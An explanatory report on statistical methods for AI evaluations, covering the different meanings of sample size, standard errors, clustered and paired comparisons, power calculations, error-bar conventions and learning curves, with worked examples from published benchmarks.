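# Sample Size and Statistical Reporting in AI Evaluations

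## Five different quantities called sample size

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how often it misbehaves. Researchers give the system a set of tasks, score the outputs and report a summary, usually a single number such as the percentage of tasks solved. Most evaluations now test large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting how a text continues. An evaluation has a finite number of tasks, but people want to use the result to support much broader claims, such as "this model can write Python". The observed score can therefore differ from the system's true performance, and standard statistical methods can estimate how large the difference is likely to be. Researchers disagree about whether those methods are enough or whether reporting a single number is itself a mistake.

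Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. "Sample size" has at least five meanings in this literature, and increasing it can improve a result, worsen it or leave it unchanged, depending on which meaning is used.

### One model and 974 programming problems

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) contains four of these quantities. It tested a family of Google models on a new benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP. The benchmark has 974 short tasks at the level of an entry-level programmer, each with three automatic tests that a program must all pass to count as correct. The models are long out of date, but the design is unusually explicit about how the problems are used: 500 for testing, 374 for training, 10 to show the model as examples, and 90 for checks during development.

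The 500 are the test questions. Write $n$ for their number.

The number of training examples, $m$, is 374. The researchers used them for fine-tuning, further training on a particular task that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Fine-tuning on this small set raised the share of problems solved by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

Prompt examples, whose number is $s$, are solved problems that the researcher puts in the model's input before the question. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement comes from the input text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this in-context learning and distinguished it strictly from fine-tuning. The largest MBPP model, without fine-tuning, solved 43.2% of the test questions with no prompt example, 55.2% with one,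 59.0% with two and 58.4% with three. The step from zero to one probably combines two changes, since the prompt without examples supplied only the name of the function to write. Results also depended a good deal on which examples the researchers chose, so $s$ does not fully describe a prompt.

Another quantity called sample size is the number of attempts per question, $K$. Language models normally generate text with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can produce different programs. Austin and colleagues ran each test question 80 times, so $K = 80$.

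The fifth quantity, $N$, is the number of uses in deployment. MBPP has no value for it because nobody deployed those models. If a company had built one into a code editor, $N$ would be the number of requests it handled. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day.

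| Symbol | What it counts | In the MBPP study | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | test questions | 500 | a more precise average score |
| $m$ | training examples | 374 | can change the expected score |
| $s$ | prompt examples | 0 to 3 | can change the expected score |
| $K$ | attempts per question | 80 | depends on how the scoring combines the attempts |
| $N$ | uses in deployment | no deployment | a higher chance that a rare event happens at least once |

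### The standard error of a percentage

Take $n$ first, since it is the one that textbook statistics handles directly. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of passing a test question picked at random. A single question gives a result of 1 or 0, and the variance of that result is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$. The square root of what is left is the standard error, with the observed share $\hat{p}$ standing in for the unknown $p$:

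$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This estimates the standard deviation that the score would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh questions. For large $n$ those repeated scores would follow the bell-shaped normal distribution closely, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Hence the usual 95% confidence interval, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for evaluations of language models:

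$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

The "95%" describes the method and not any one interval. If many teams each drew their own questions and computed an interval this way, about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true value.

Here is the calculation for a model that answers 80% of its questions correctly.

| Test questions ($n$) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2% to 87.8% |
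| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 79.2% to 80.8% |

The standard error is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it always takes four times as many questions. The first 900 extra questions reduce it by 2.7 points, and the next 9,000 reduce it by less than 1 more point.

Differences between two models are noisier still, since each score contributes its own error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand questions is frequently within the noise. The formula bears this out. Two models near 80% on 2,000 questions have standard errors of 0.9 points each, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.3, and a 2-point gap is well short of 1.96 times that. (This treats the two scores as independent. Comparing the models question by question usually does better.)

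For MBPP, the formula gives the 59.0% score a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval from 54.7% to 63.3%. The results are therefore no reason to think that two prompt examples work better than three. But the 15.8-point gap between no examples and two is roughly five times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to produce it.

The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger population of possible questions. When several questions share a source, such as one passage of text, the formula can make the result look far more precise than it is, and the usual correction is a clustered standard error. The standard error also covers more than the variation between reruns of a test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from generating answers to a given question from the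 noise due to having only a finite sample of questions. In the MBPP study, the same set-up solved 59.0% of the problems in one run and 59.6% in another, a difference of three problems. Those 0.6 points are far too small to use as the margin of error, because both runs used the same 500 questions and the difference therefore leaves out the noise from sampling questions.

### What moves the score and what only sharpens it

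Let $\mu$ be the average probability of a correct answer over the whole population of questions. This is the target quantity, the true value that the reported score is meant to estimate. The expected value of the observed average is $\mu$ when $n$ is 100, and it is still $\mu$ when $n$ is 10,000. A larger test scatters less around the same centre. An actual score may well move when the test grows, from 83% down to 80% for instance, but it was as likely to move by luck in one direction as in the other. (Some scores are not plain averages, and for those $n$ can shift the expected value too.)

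Training examples and prompt examples, by contrast, change the system under test, or at least the conditions under which it works, so there is a different $\mu$ to estimate. Adding 374 training examples gives a new set of weights, while adding two prompt examples leaves the weights alone but changes the input for every question. The same pattern appears outside coding. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no prompt example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. Adding test questions would not turn the 64.3% into the 71.2%, because the two scores estimate different quantities. More training or prompt examples can also leave the expected score flat, and sometimes they lower it.

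Attempts are harder to classify because $K$ can serve either purpose. One option, which Miller uses, is to score each question by the mean of its $K$ results. This leaves the expected score unchanged and reduces the standard error, but only up to a point, because extra attempts don't reduce the variation from the choice of questions. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, is a recent example, with 1,000 tasks, three runs of each and a 95% interval around the overall mean.

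The other option is to count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. For a question that the model gets right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

and this climbs with $K$ whenever $p$ is above zero and below one. A question with $p = 0.02$ is close to hopeless with one attempt. With 80 attempts it counts as solved about 80% of the time. The MBPP percentages quoted so far are of this kind, and Austin and colleagues note that many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs among the 80. They also report the average. With two prompt examples, the model solved 59.0% of the problems at least once, while 15.14% of its programs were correct. Both figures describe the same 40,000 programs.

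The literature calls the "at least once" measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. On SWE-bench Lite, a harder benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a model's score rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which reanalyses those runs, finds that each attempt took 9.9 steps on average, such as searching or editing the code. The higher figures matter to a user only if something, such as a set of tests, can pick out the attempt that worked.

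The same algebra applies to deployment, with $N$ uses in place of $K$ and usually a failure in place of a success. Suppose that one generated program in 10,000 deletes a file it should have left alone. An evaluation with 1,000 questions and a single attempt at each has about a 90% chance of producing no such program. Over 100,000 independent uses, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. The failure rate per use is the same in both calculations, but the probability that the failure happens to somebody grows with $N$, and developers care about that probability when the failure is serious enough.

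### Where the names collide

The term "evaluation dataset size" causes the most confusion. Some researchers evaluate representations, the internal numerical descriptions that a trained model computes from its input. They freeze the model, train a small predictor on top of it with labelled examples, and test the predictor on new cases. Because the labelled examples serve to evaluate the representation, some of these papers use "evaluation dataset size" to mean $m$, the number of examples that train the predictor, rather than $n$.

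Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show how easily these quantities are confused. Their post on measuring representations describes a plot with "the size of the training set" on the horizontal axis, but later refers to the same data as small and large "evaluation datasets". They find that some common measures change their ranking of representations as this dataset grows. This is natural if the dataset's size is $m$, the number of training examples, because one representation may be best for learning from few examples and another for learning from many. A reader who takes the size to be $n$, the number of test questions, will instead conclude that adding questions systematically changes which model ranks first, which contradicts the statisticians' point that it only narrows the error bars.

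Papers use the letter $n$ for four of the five quantities, so the notation alone doesn't show which one is meant. Miller uses $n$ for test questions. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use it for training examples, Jones and colleagues for uses in deployment, and Chen and colleagues for the attempts they generate per problem. $K$ is also ambiguous, since Miller uses it for attempts and Brown and colleagues use it for prompt examples.

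Other common terms also have more than one meaning. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, part of the documentation for the widely used testing framework Inspect Evals, uses "sample" for one test question and "epochs" for repeated attempts at it. In machine learning generally, an epoch is one pass through the training data. *Large Language Monkeys* uses "coverage" for the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. From here on, this report uses the word only in its statistical sense, the share of repetitions in which an interval method captures the true value. "Learning curve" here means expected performance on new cases plotted against $m$, although many people use the term for a plot of a model's error during a single training run.

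### The answers on offer

The main proposals for reporting results concern different quantities. Miller wants scores reported with their uncertainty, so that readers can tell how far the result might have differed with other questions. Viering and Loog favour a curve over training data, because which of two learning methods performs better can change as $m$ grows, and a single number doesn't show this. Whitney and colleagues instead fix a level of performance in advance and measure how much data it takes to reach it. For repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* plots results against $K$ to show how many more problems can be solved. For deployment, Jones and colleagues plot results against $N$ to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

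## The case for one score with its standard error

Miller, writing at the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, starts from the claim that an evaluation is an experiment, and that scientists in other fields have long known how to analyse experiments. He treats the $n$ test questions as a random sample from a larger, hypothetical population and aims to estimate $\mu$, the model's average score over that population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, explains that this approach is appealing because conclusions from one test should generally still hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

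Miller's running example is a choice between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for work that mixes coding and mathematics. The example uses three benchmarks: MATH, a set of mathematical reasoning problems; HumanEval, the programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex; and MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions ($n$) | Galleon | Dreadnought | Difference |
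|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% (2.9) | 86.7% (2.7) | −3.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% (0.9) | 78.0% (0.8) | −2.7 |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors in percentage points, recomputed here from the formula for a percentage. Miller prints some of them a few tenths higher. He also gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score as both 87.7% and 86.7%, but only 86.7% fits his stated difference of 3.1 points. Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, by slightly wider margins than Galleon's lead on the third. Miller argues that a careful analyst would still lean towards Galleon.

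### Difficulty and luck

The formula for a percentage works only when each question scores 1 or 0. Many benchmarks give partial credit. Write $y_i$ for the score on question $i$ and $\bar{y}$ for the average score. The general standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was unusual at the time for printing confidence intervals, but it used the percentage formula throughout, even for benchmarks with partial credit. Miller points out that this tends to make the intervals for those benchmarks too wide. In the extreme case where every answer earned exactly half marks, the scores would not vary, but the formula would give the same interval as if half the answers were right and half were wrong.

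He then splits each score into two parts:

$$y_i = x_i + e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the average the model would reach on question $i$ over endless attempts, and $e_i$ is the luck of a particular attempt. If a model passes a question 70% of the time, $x_i$ is 0.7 and $e_i$ is either +0.3 or −0.7. With $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of $e_i$, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

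$\mathrm{Var}(x)$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$ is the average variance due to luck. The mean of $K$ attempts at a question has variance $\sigma_i^2/K$ around $x_i$, so extra attempts shrink only the second term.

How much this helps depends on the questions. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that $x_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12. A pass-or-fail attempt has variance $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6 over that range. The total is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 for one attempt and 1/12 + 1/(6$K$) for $K$ attempts, so the variance with $K$ attempts, as a fraction of the variance with one, is

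$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

| Attempts per question ($K$) | Variance, relative to one attempt | Standard error, relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| no limit | 33% | 58% |

Making four attempts per question halves the variance but takes four times as many model runs. Doubling the number of questions also halves it and takes only twice as many. Repeated attempts are therefore the better choice mainly when more questions aren't available, as is usually the case for anyone running a published benchmark. They also help less than the table implies if the model almost always passes or almost always fails each question, because its results then vary little between attempts.

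When there are ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, the correct method is to average the ten answers to each question, then apply the general formula to the 1,000 averages. In the evenly spread case, treating the answers as 10,000 independent results gives a standard error of 0.5 points instead of the correct 1.0.

On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can remove the randomness that comes from sampling answers. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct letter as the score instead of sampling an answer. This gives the same score as averaging over unlimited attempts. It doesn't work for models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of the final letter then depends on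 the reasoning, which varies between attempts.

Miller advises against reducing variance by setting the temperature to zero, although this takes less compute than running more attempts. In most language models, temperature controls how randomly the model chooses among the possible tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable one, so repeated answers should agree. For example, on a set of true-or-false questions, the probability of a correct answer at temperature one might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes a certain pass and every probability below it a certain failure, so $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt was already 1/4, so the evaluator has gained nothing and can no longer reduce the variance with more attempts.

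Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluation measures. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature one and 75% at temperature zero. The 75% is valid for someone who will deploy the model at temperature zero, but it is a biased estimate of performance at temperature one. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for software-engineering evaluations, cites an experiment on 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's code could still differ between runs at temperature zero.

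### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks violate the assumption that questions are independent draws. In the reading comprehension tests DROP and RACE-H, several questions refer to the same passage. MGSM consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong, so another question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new one.

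The clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, allows for this. Let $y_{i,c}$ be the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$. Then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i}(y_{i,c}-\bar{y})(y_{j,c}-\bar{y})}$$

The triple sum adds up, for every pair of different questions in the same cluster, the product of their scores' deviations from the average. If both questions score above the average, or both below it, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If results within clusters are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the simple standard error remains. If all the questions in a cluster share the same result, the cluster counts as one observation.

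Miller measured the effect on real data from Anthropic's models. The last column below converts his results into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
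| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP measures the average less precisely than RACE-H, even though it has nearly three times as many questions. This is why Miller says the Llama 3 report's confidence intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow, although its intervals for partial-credit scores tend to be too wide.

The correction accounts only for clusters that the analyst has labelled. A shared passage is obvious, but a shared template or code repository may not be. In its summary, Anthropic advises clustering on whatever unit the designers selected at random, such as the passage.

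### Comparing two models on the same questions

A score usually means something only beside another score. If two evaluations are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

When both models answer the same questions, this formula wastes information because some of the variation comes from question difficulty, which affects both models' scores. The alternative is to take the difference $y_{A,i}-y_{B,i}$ on each question and apply the general formula to those $n$ differences.

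Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 150. Only A is right on 90, and only B is right on 60. A scores 79% and B scores 76%.

Treating the scores as independent gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% interval from −0.7 to 6.7, so the models might well be equal. When the differences are taken question by question, the 850 questions on which the models agree count only in the denominator. The standard error falls to 1.2 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4, which excludes zero.

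The gain depends on the correlation between the two models' question scores:

$$SE_{A-B,\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(y_A,y_B)}$$

The correlation in the invented case is 0.57. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular evaluations. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation, so correlations in that range reduce it by 30% to 70% with no extra model runs.

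Miller's paired analysis puts Galleon's lead over Dreadnought on MATH between 1.2 and 3.8 points. The interval is −7.2 to +1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to +0.7 on MGSM, where the standard errors are clustered by problem. The printed HumanEval figures don't quite follow from Miller's formulas; recomputing gives −7.7 to +1.5, which also includes zero.

Whether Dreadnought's lead on MGSM is statistically significant depends on whether the analysis accounts for clustering. A paired analysis that ignored the shared problems would put the lead between 0.8 and 4.6 points, making it appear statistically significant.

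So only the MATH result is statistically significant, and it favours Galleon. Miller is right that two wins out of three prove little, but his suggestion that a careful analyst would tend towards the opposite conclusion goes further than the data support. Most of the MGSM interval lies on Dreadnought's side. A non-significant difference doesn't settle which model is better, and it is weak evidence that they are equal. The safer reading is that Galleon is better at MATH and the other two comparisons remain open.

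### How many questions a comparison needs

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether a comparison has any prospect of settling the question. Suppose the evaluator will call a difference real if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. When the models are equally good, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would pass the threshold only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. That 80% is the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

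Setting the difference $\delta$ equal to 2.80 paired standard errors and solving for $n$ gives Miller's formula:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

$\omega^2$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' long-run averages. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' average variances due to luck, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are their attempts per question. For a 3-point difference, with $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and no variance due to luck, the formula gives about 969 questions. Miller suggests on this basis that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

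The 1/9 seems to be an arithmetic slip. Miller derives it from a case in which both models' averages are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is then 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, and the requirement should be about 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The slip matters little, because one third is still a plausible correlation and the error overstates the number of questions needed.

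The assumption that luck doesn't affect scores matters more. It fits scores based on next-token probabilities, which most current evaluations can't use. With one sampled attempt per question and evenly spread difficulty, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are 1/6 each. The sum in the formula then rises from 1/9 to 4/9, which quadruples the number of questions required to nearly 3,900. Ten attempts per question reduce it to about 1,260. A thousand questions is therefore close to the minimum needed under favourable conditions.

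If $n$ is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect:

$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Miller reports that with 198 questions and the same variances as before (1/9 and 1/6), raising $K$, the number of attempts per question, from 1 to 10 for both models lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6. With HumanEval's 164 questions and one attempt at each, the smallest detectable difference is 14.6 points. Under these assumptions, HumanEval had little chance of detecting a 3.1-point difference between Galleon and Dreadnought. Miller notes that researchers can use this calculation to decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

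Governments have begun to recommend the same step. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for organisations that test other people's models. It advises evaluators to assess a benchmark's statistical power and to weigh that power against their budget when choosing how many questions and attempts to use.

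### Error bars that readers misread

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beside or beneath each score. In a table, this is clear enough to readers who know to double it for an approximate 95% confidence interval. Charts often show it as a bar extending one standard error either way, and readers mistake that bar for a 95% interval.

Arawjo (2026) explains the problem in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error either way is roughly a 68% confidence interval, about half the width of a 95% interval, but people treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their one-standard-error bars just touch, the difference between the scores is only 1.41 times its standard error. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16%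 of the time. If their 95% bars just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

Readers can tell which kind of error bar they are looking at in few charts. Arawjo finds that developers who plot error bars almost always use standard errors and often leave them unlabelled. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its margins only a "range". Anthropic described some recent error bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they showed a standard error or an interval. (The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recomputing a score on many random resamples of the data. Resampling only within problems, if that is what happened, would measure the variation between attempts at the same problem but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.) The only report Arawjo came across with clearly labelled 95% intervals was from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can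 complete.

Arawjo recommends 95% intervals by default, always labeled. This would remove the worst misreadings, but even correct 95% bars are a poor way to compare two models on the same questions. In the invented case above, model A's bar runs from 76.5% to 81.5% and model B's from 73.4% to 78.6%. The bars overlap by about 2 points, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero. To show which of two models is better, a chart should plot the difference and its interval.

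### What evaluators report

Most researchers who publish benchmarks are not yet choosing between kinds of error bar, because they compare results without any. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark for language models, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

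The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts read what remained. The review misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging 0.52 across all the survey's questions on 46 papers that two people coded, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, coding errors would have to be very large to turn 16% into a majority.

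*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that the 16.0% figure doesn't mean every reported difference is noise. A 20-point lead on 5,000 independent questions is real even if no one reports an interval. The figure also doesn't describe practice since Miller's paper, which appeared at the very end of the period it covers. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, says that statistical methods have been adopted unevenly and argues that the necessary tools already exist.

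Bean and colleagues, like Miller, regard the questions in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set. Treating that sample as random is an idealisation for most benchmarks, since only 17.1% of those in the review used random sampling even for part of their questions. Bean and colleagues ask authors to report the number of questions, justify the statistical power it gives, and include an uncertainty estimate with every main score.

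The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted similar advice. On 30 January 2026 it released an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. NIST's accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and NAAIMES was still linking to the initial draft in July 2026.

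Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by researchers there, gives more detail. The draft names the same two sources of variation as Miller, the randomness of the model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of questions. It encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. (In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on a wider population of questions.)

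The Princeton researchers support the draft but object that accuracy, however carefully measured, leaves out reliability. Their argument fits Miller's formula. Suppose that one system always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves every task with probability 0.7. With one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, both have an expected score of 70% and a standard error of 1.4 points. All the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ in the first system and luck in the second. A company could keep the first system away from the tasks it fails, but the second could fail any task. Miller repeats attempts to average out the luck, while the Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times on 14 models, want the amount of luck reported as a finding.

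Ortin builds this distinction into his standard by requiring evaluators to report a system's average quality, its variation from run to run, and a confidence interval for each main result. His intervals, though, come from repeated runs under fixed conditions. For a benchmark, they reflect uncertainty about the average on those particular questions, whereas Miller's also account for other questions the benchmark might have contained. Two papers can therefore report 95% intervals for the same benchmark that measure different kinds of uncertainty.

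### Publishing the result for every question

An outsider can't do a paired comparison from two published averages, because it requires each model's score on each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores. To compute a clustered standard error, they also need the cluster label for each question. If developers published these data, anyone could compute the right interval, even where the original report had none.

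Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues had already called for this in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), but for a different reason, which is that averages conceal where a system fails. Their example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong on 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. A standard error around the 90% would not have revealed this difference between groups, because it describes only how far the average might be off. The average also depends on the mix of faces in the test, so the same system would have scored much higher on light-skinned faces alone.

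They therefore want researchers to break down results by features that might affect performance, explain how they averaged the results, and release every recorded result along with information about each test question. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, though that figure predates the current generation of language models.

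Breaking a score down by category makes each estimate less precise and raises the risk of false alarms. If an evaluator splits 1,000 questions into 20 equal categories, each has 50 questions, and a score of 80% in one of them has a standard error of 5.7 points by the usual formula, which is itself unreliable at small $n$. Comparing two equally good models separately in all 20 categories, at the 5% level, gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the categories are independent. Burnell and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend larger and more varied tests, corrections for multiple comparisons, and deciding in advance which features matter.

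They also acknowledge why researchers hold results back. Preparing the data takes work that brings little credit, others might find flaws or publish first, and some data are private. They cite HELM as a counterexample, a broad benchmark whose creators released question-level results for many models.

If an evaluator publishes the questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and inflate the scores. NAAIMES suggests keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. The evaluator can still release a table listing each question's number, its cluster label and the score on every attempt. That table is enough for all of Miller's calculations, but readers can't learn from it what the failed questions have in common.

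## The case for reporting performance against training data

Miller's error bars describe a system that already exists. Someone who plans to train a system further, or to choose a learning method before collecting data for it, also needs to know how the true score will change as the number of training examples grows. A standard error around the current score doesn't cover that change, however many test questions went into it. Viering and Loog therefore want researchers to publish learning curves routinely, partly to counter the field's "fixation on bold numbers", the winning scores that papers print in bold.

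### Estimating the curve

A learning algorithm $A$ takes a training set $S_m$ of $m$ randomly drawn examples and returns a predictor. The risk $R$ of that predictor is its expected loss on a new case. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the risk is just the error rate. The learning curve plots the average risk over all possible training sets of size $m$:

$$\bar{R}_m(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_m}\left[R(A(S_m))\right]$$

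Without the average, a curve could rise or fall because one set of 20 examples happened to be unusually helpful.

Researchers can't draw unlimited training sets, so they reuse the data they have. One method is to train on $m$ randomly chosen labelled examples, test on the rest, and average the results over several random choices. They then repeat this for other values of $m$. The runs at each size share examples and so are not independent, which makes the spread of their results only a rough guide to the uncertainty of the average.

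Most learning algorithms have hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses before training. The best values can depend strongly on the number of training examples, $m$. If a researcher tunes a method on 10,000 examples and keeps those settings at 100, the method will look worse at 100 than it would if retuned, and its curve may cross another method's only because of the poor settings. Viering and Loog therefore recommend retuning for every training set.

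They also suggest a logarithmic horizontal axis. On a linear axis that runs to 100,000 examples, sizes below 1,000 take up only 1% of the width. Sizes that double at each step are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and require little extra computation. Training once at each of 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 6,400 uses 12,700 examples in total, less than twice the largest run alone. Repeats and retuning add much more, since 10 repeats and 20 candidate settings at each size multiply the total by 200.

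The average curve also doesn't show how much results vary between training sets. A company that will train only once may get a result far from the curve when $m$ is small. Viering and Loog suggest plotting quartiles or other percentiles as well, which would show the company how poor its result could be with an unlucky training set. Averaging can even change the curve's shape, since curves that each fall exponentially can have an average that appears to fall much more slowly.

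### When the ranking reverses

The main argument for curves is that the better of two methods at one value of $m$ can be the worse at another. Suppose method A has an error rate of $0.10 + 0.5/\sqrt{m}$ and method B has $0.05 + 1/\sqrt{m}$. A has the lower error when $m$ is small, but B's error approaches half of A's as $m$ grows. They are equal when $0.5/\sqrt{m} = 0.05$, which gives $\sqrt{m} = 10$ and $m = 100$.

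| Training examples ($m$) | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0% | 25.0% | A |
| 100 | 15.0% | 15.0% | equal |
| 400 | 12.5% | 10.0% | B |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 6.0% | B |

If a researcher compares the methods at $m = 25$ with 10,000 test questions, the difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points even without pairing, and A's 5-point lead is more than eight times that. This is very strong evidence that A is better with 25 training examples, but someone with 400 would be wrong to choose A because of it. Adding test questions at $m = 25$ would not reveal this problem, because it would only strengthen the evidence for A.

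Learning curves can cross on real data. *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003) compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs in a single formula, with decision trees, which classify by a series of splits and can represent more complex rules. According to Viering and Loog, the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, where logistic regression did better with small training sets and trees did better with large ones. In a similar comparison by Ng and Jordan, the curves for logistic regression and naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, crossed on 7 of 15 datasets.

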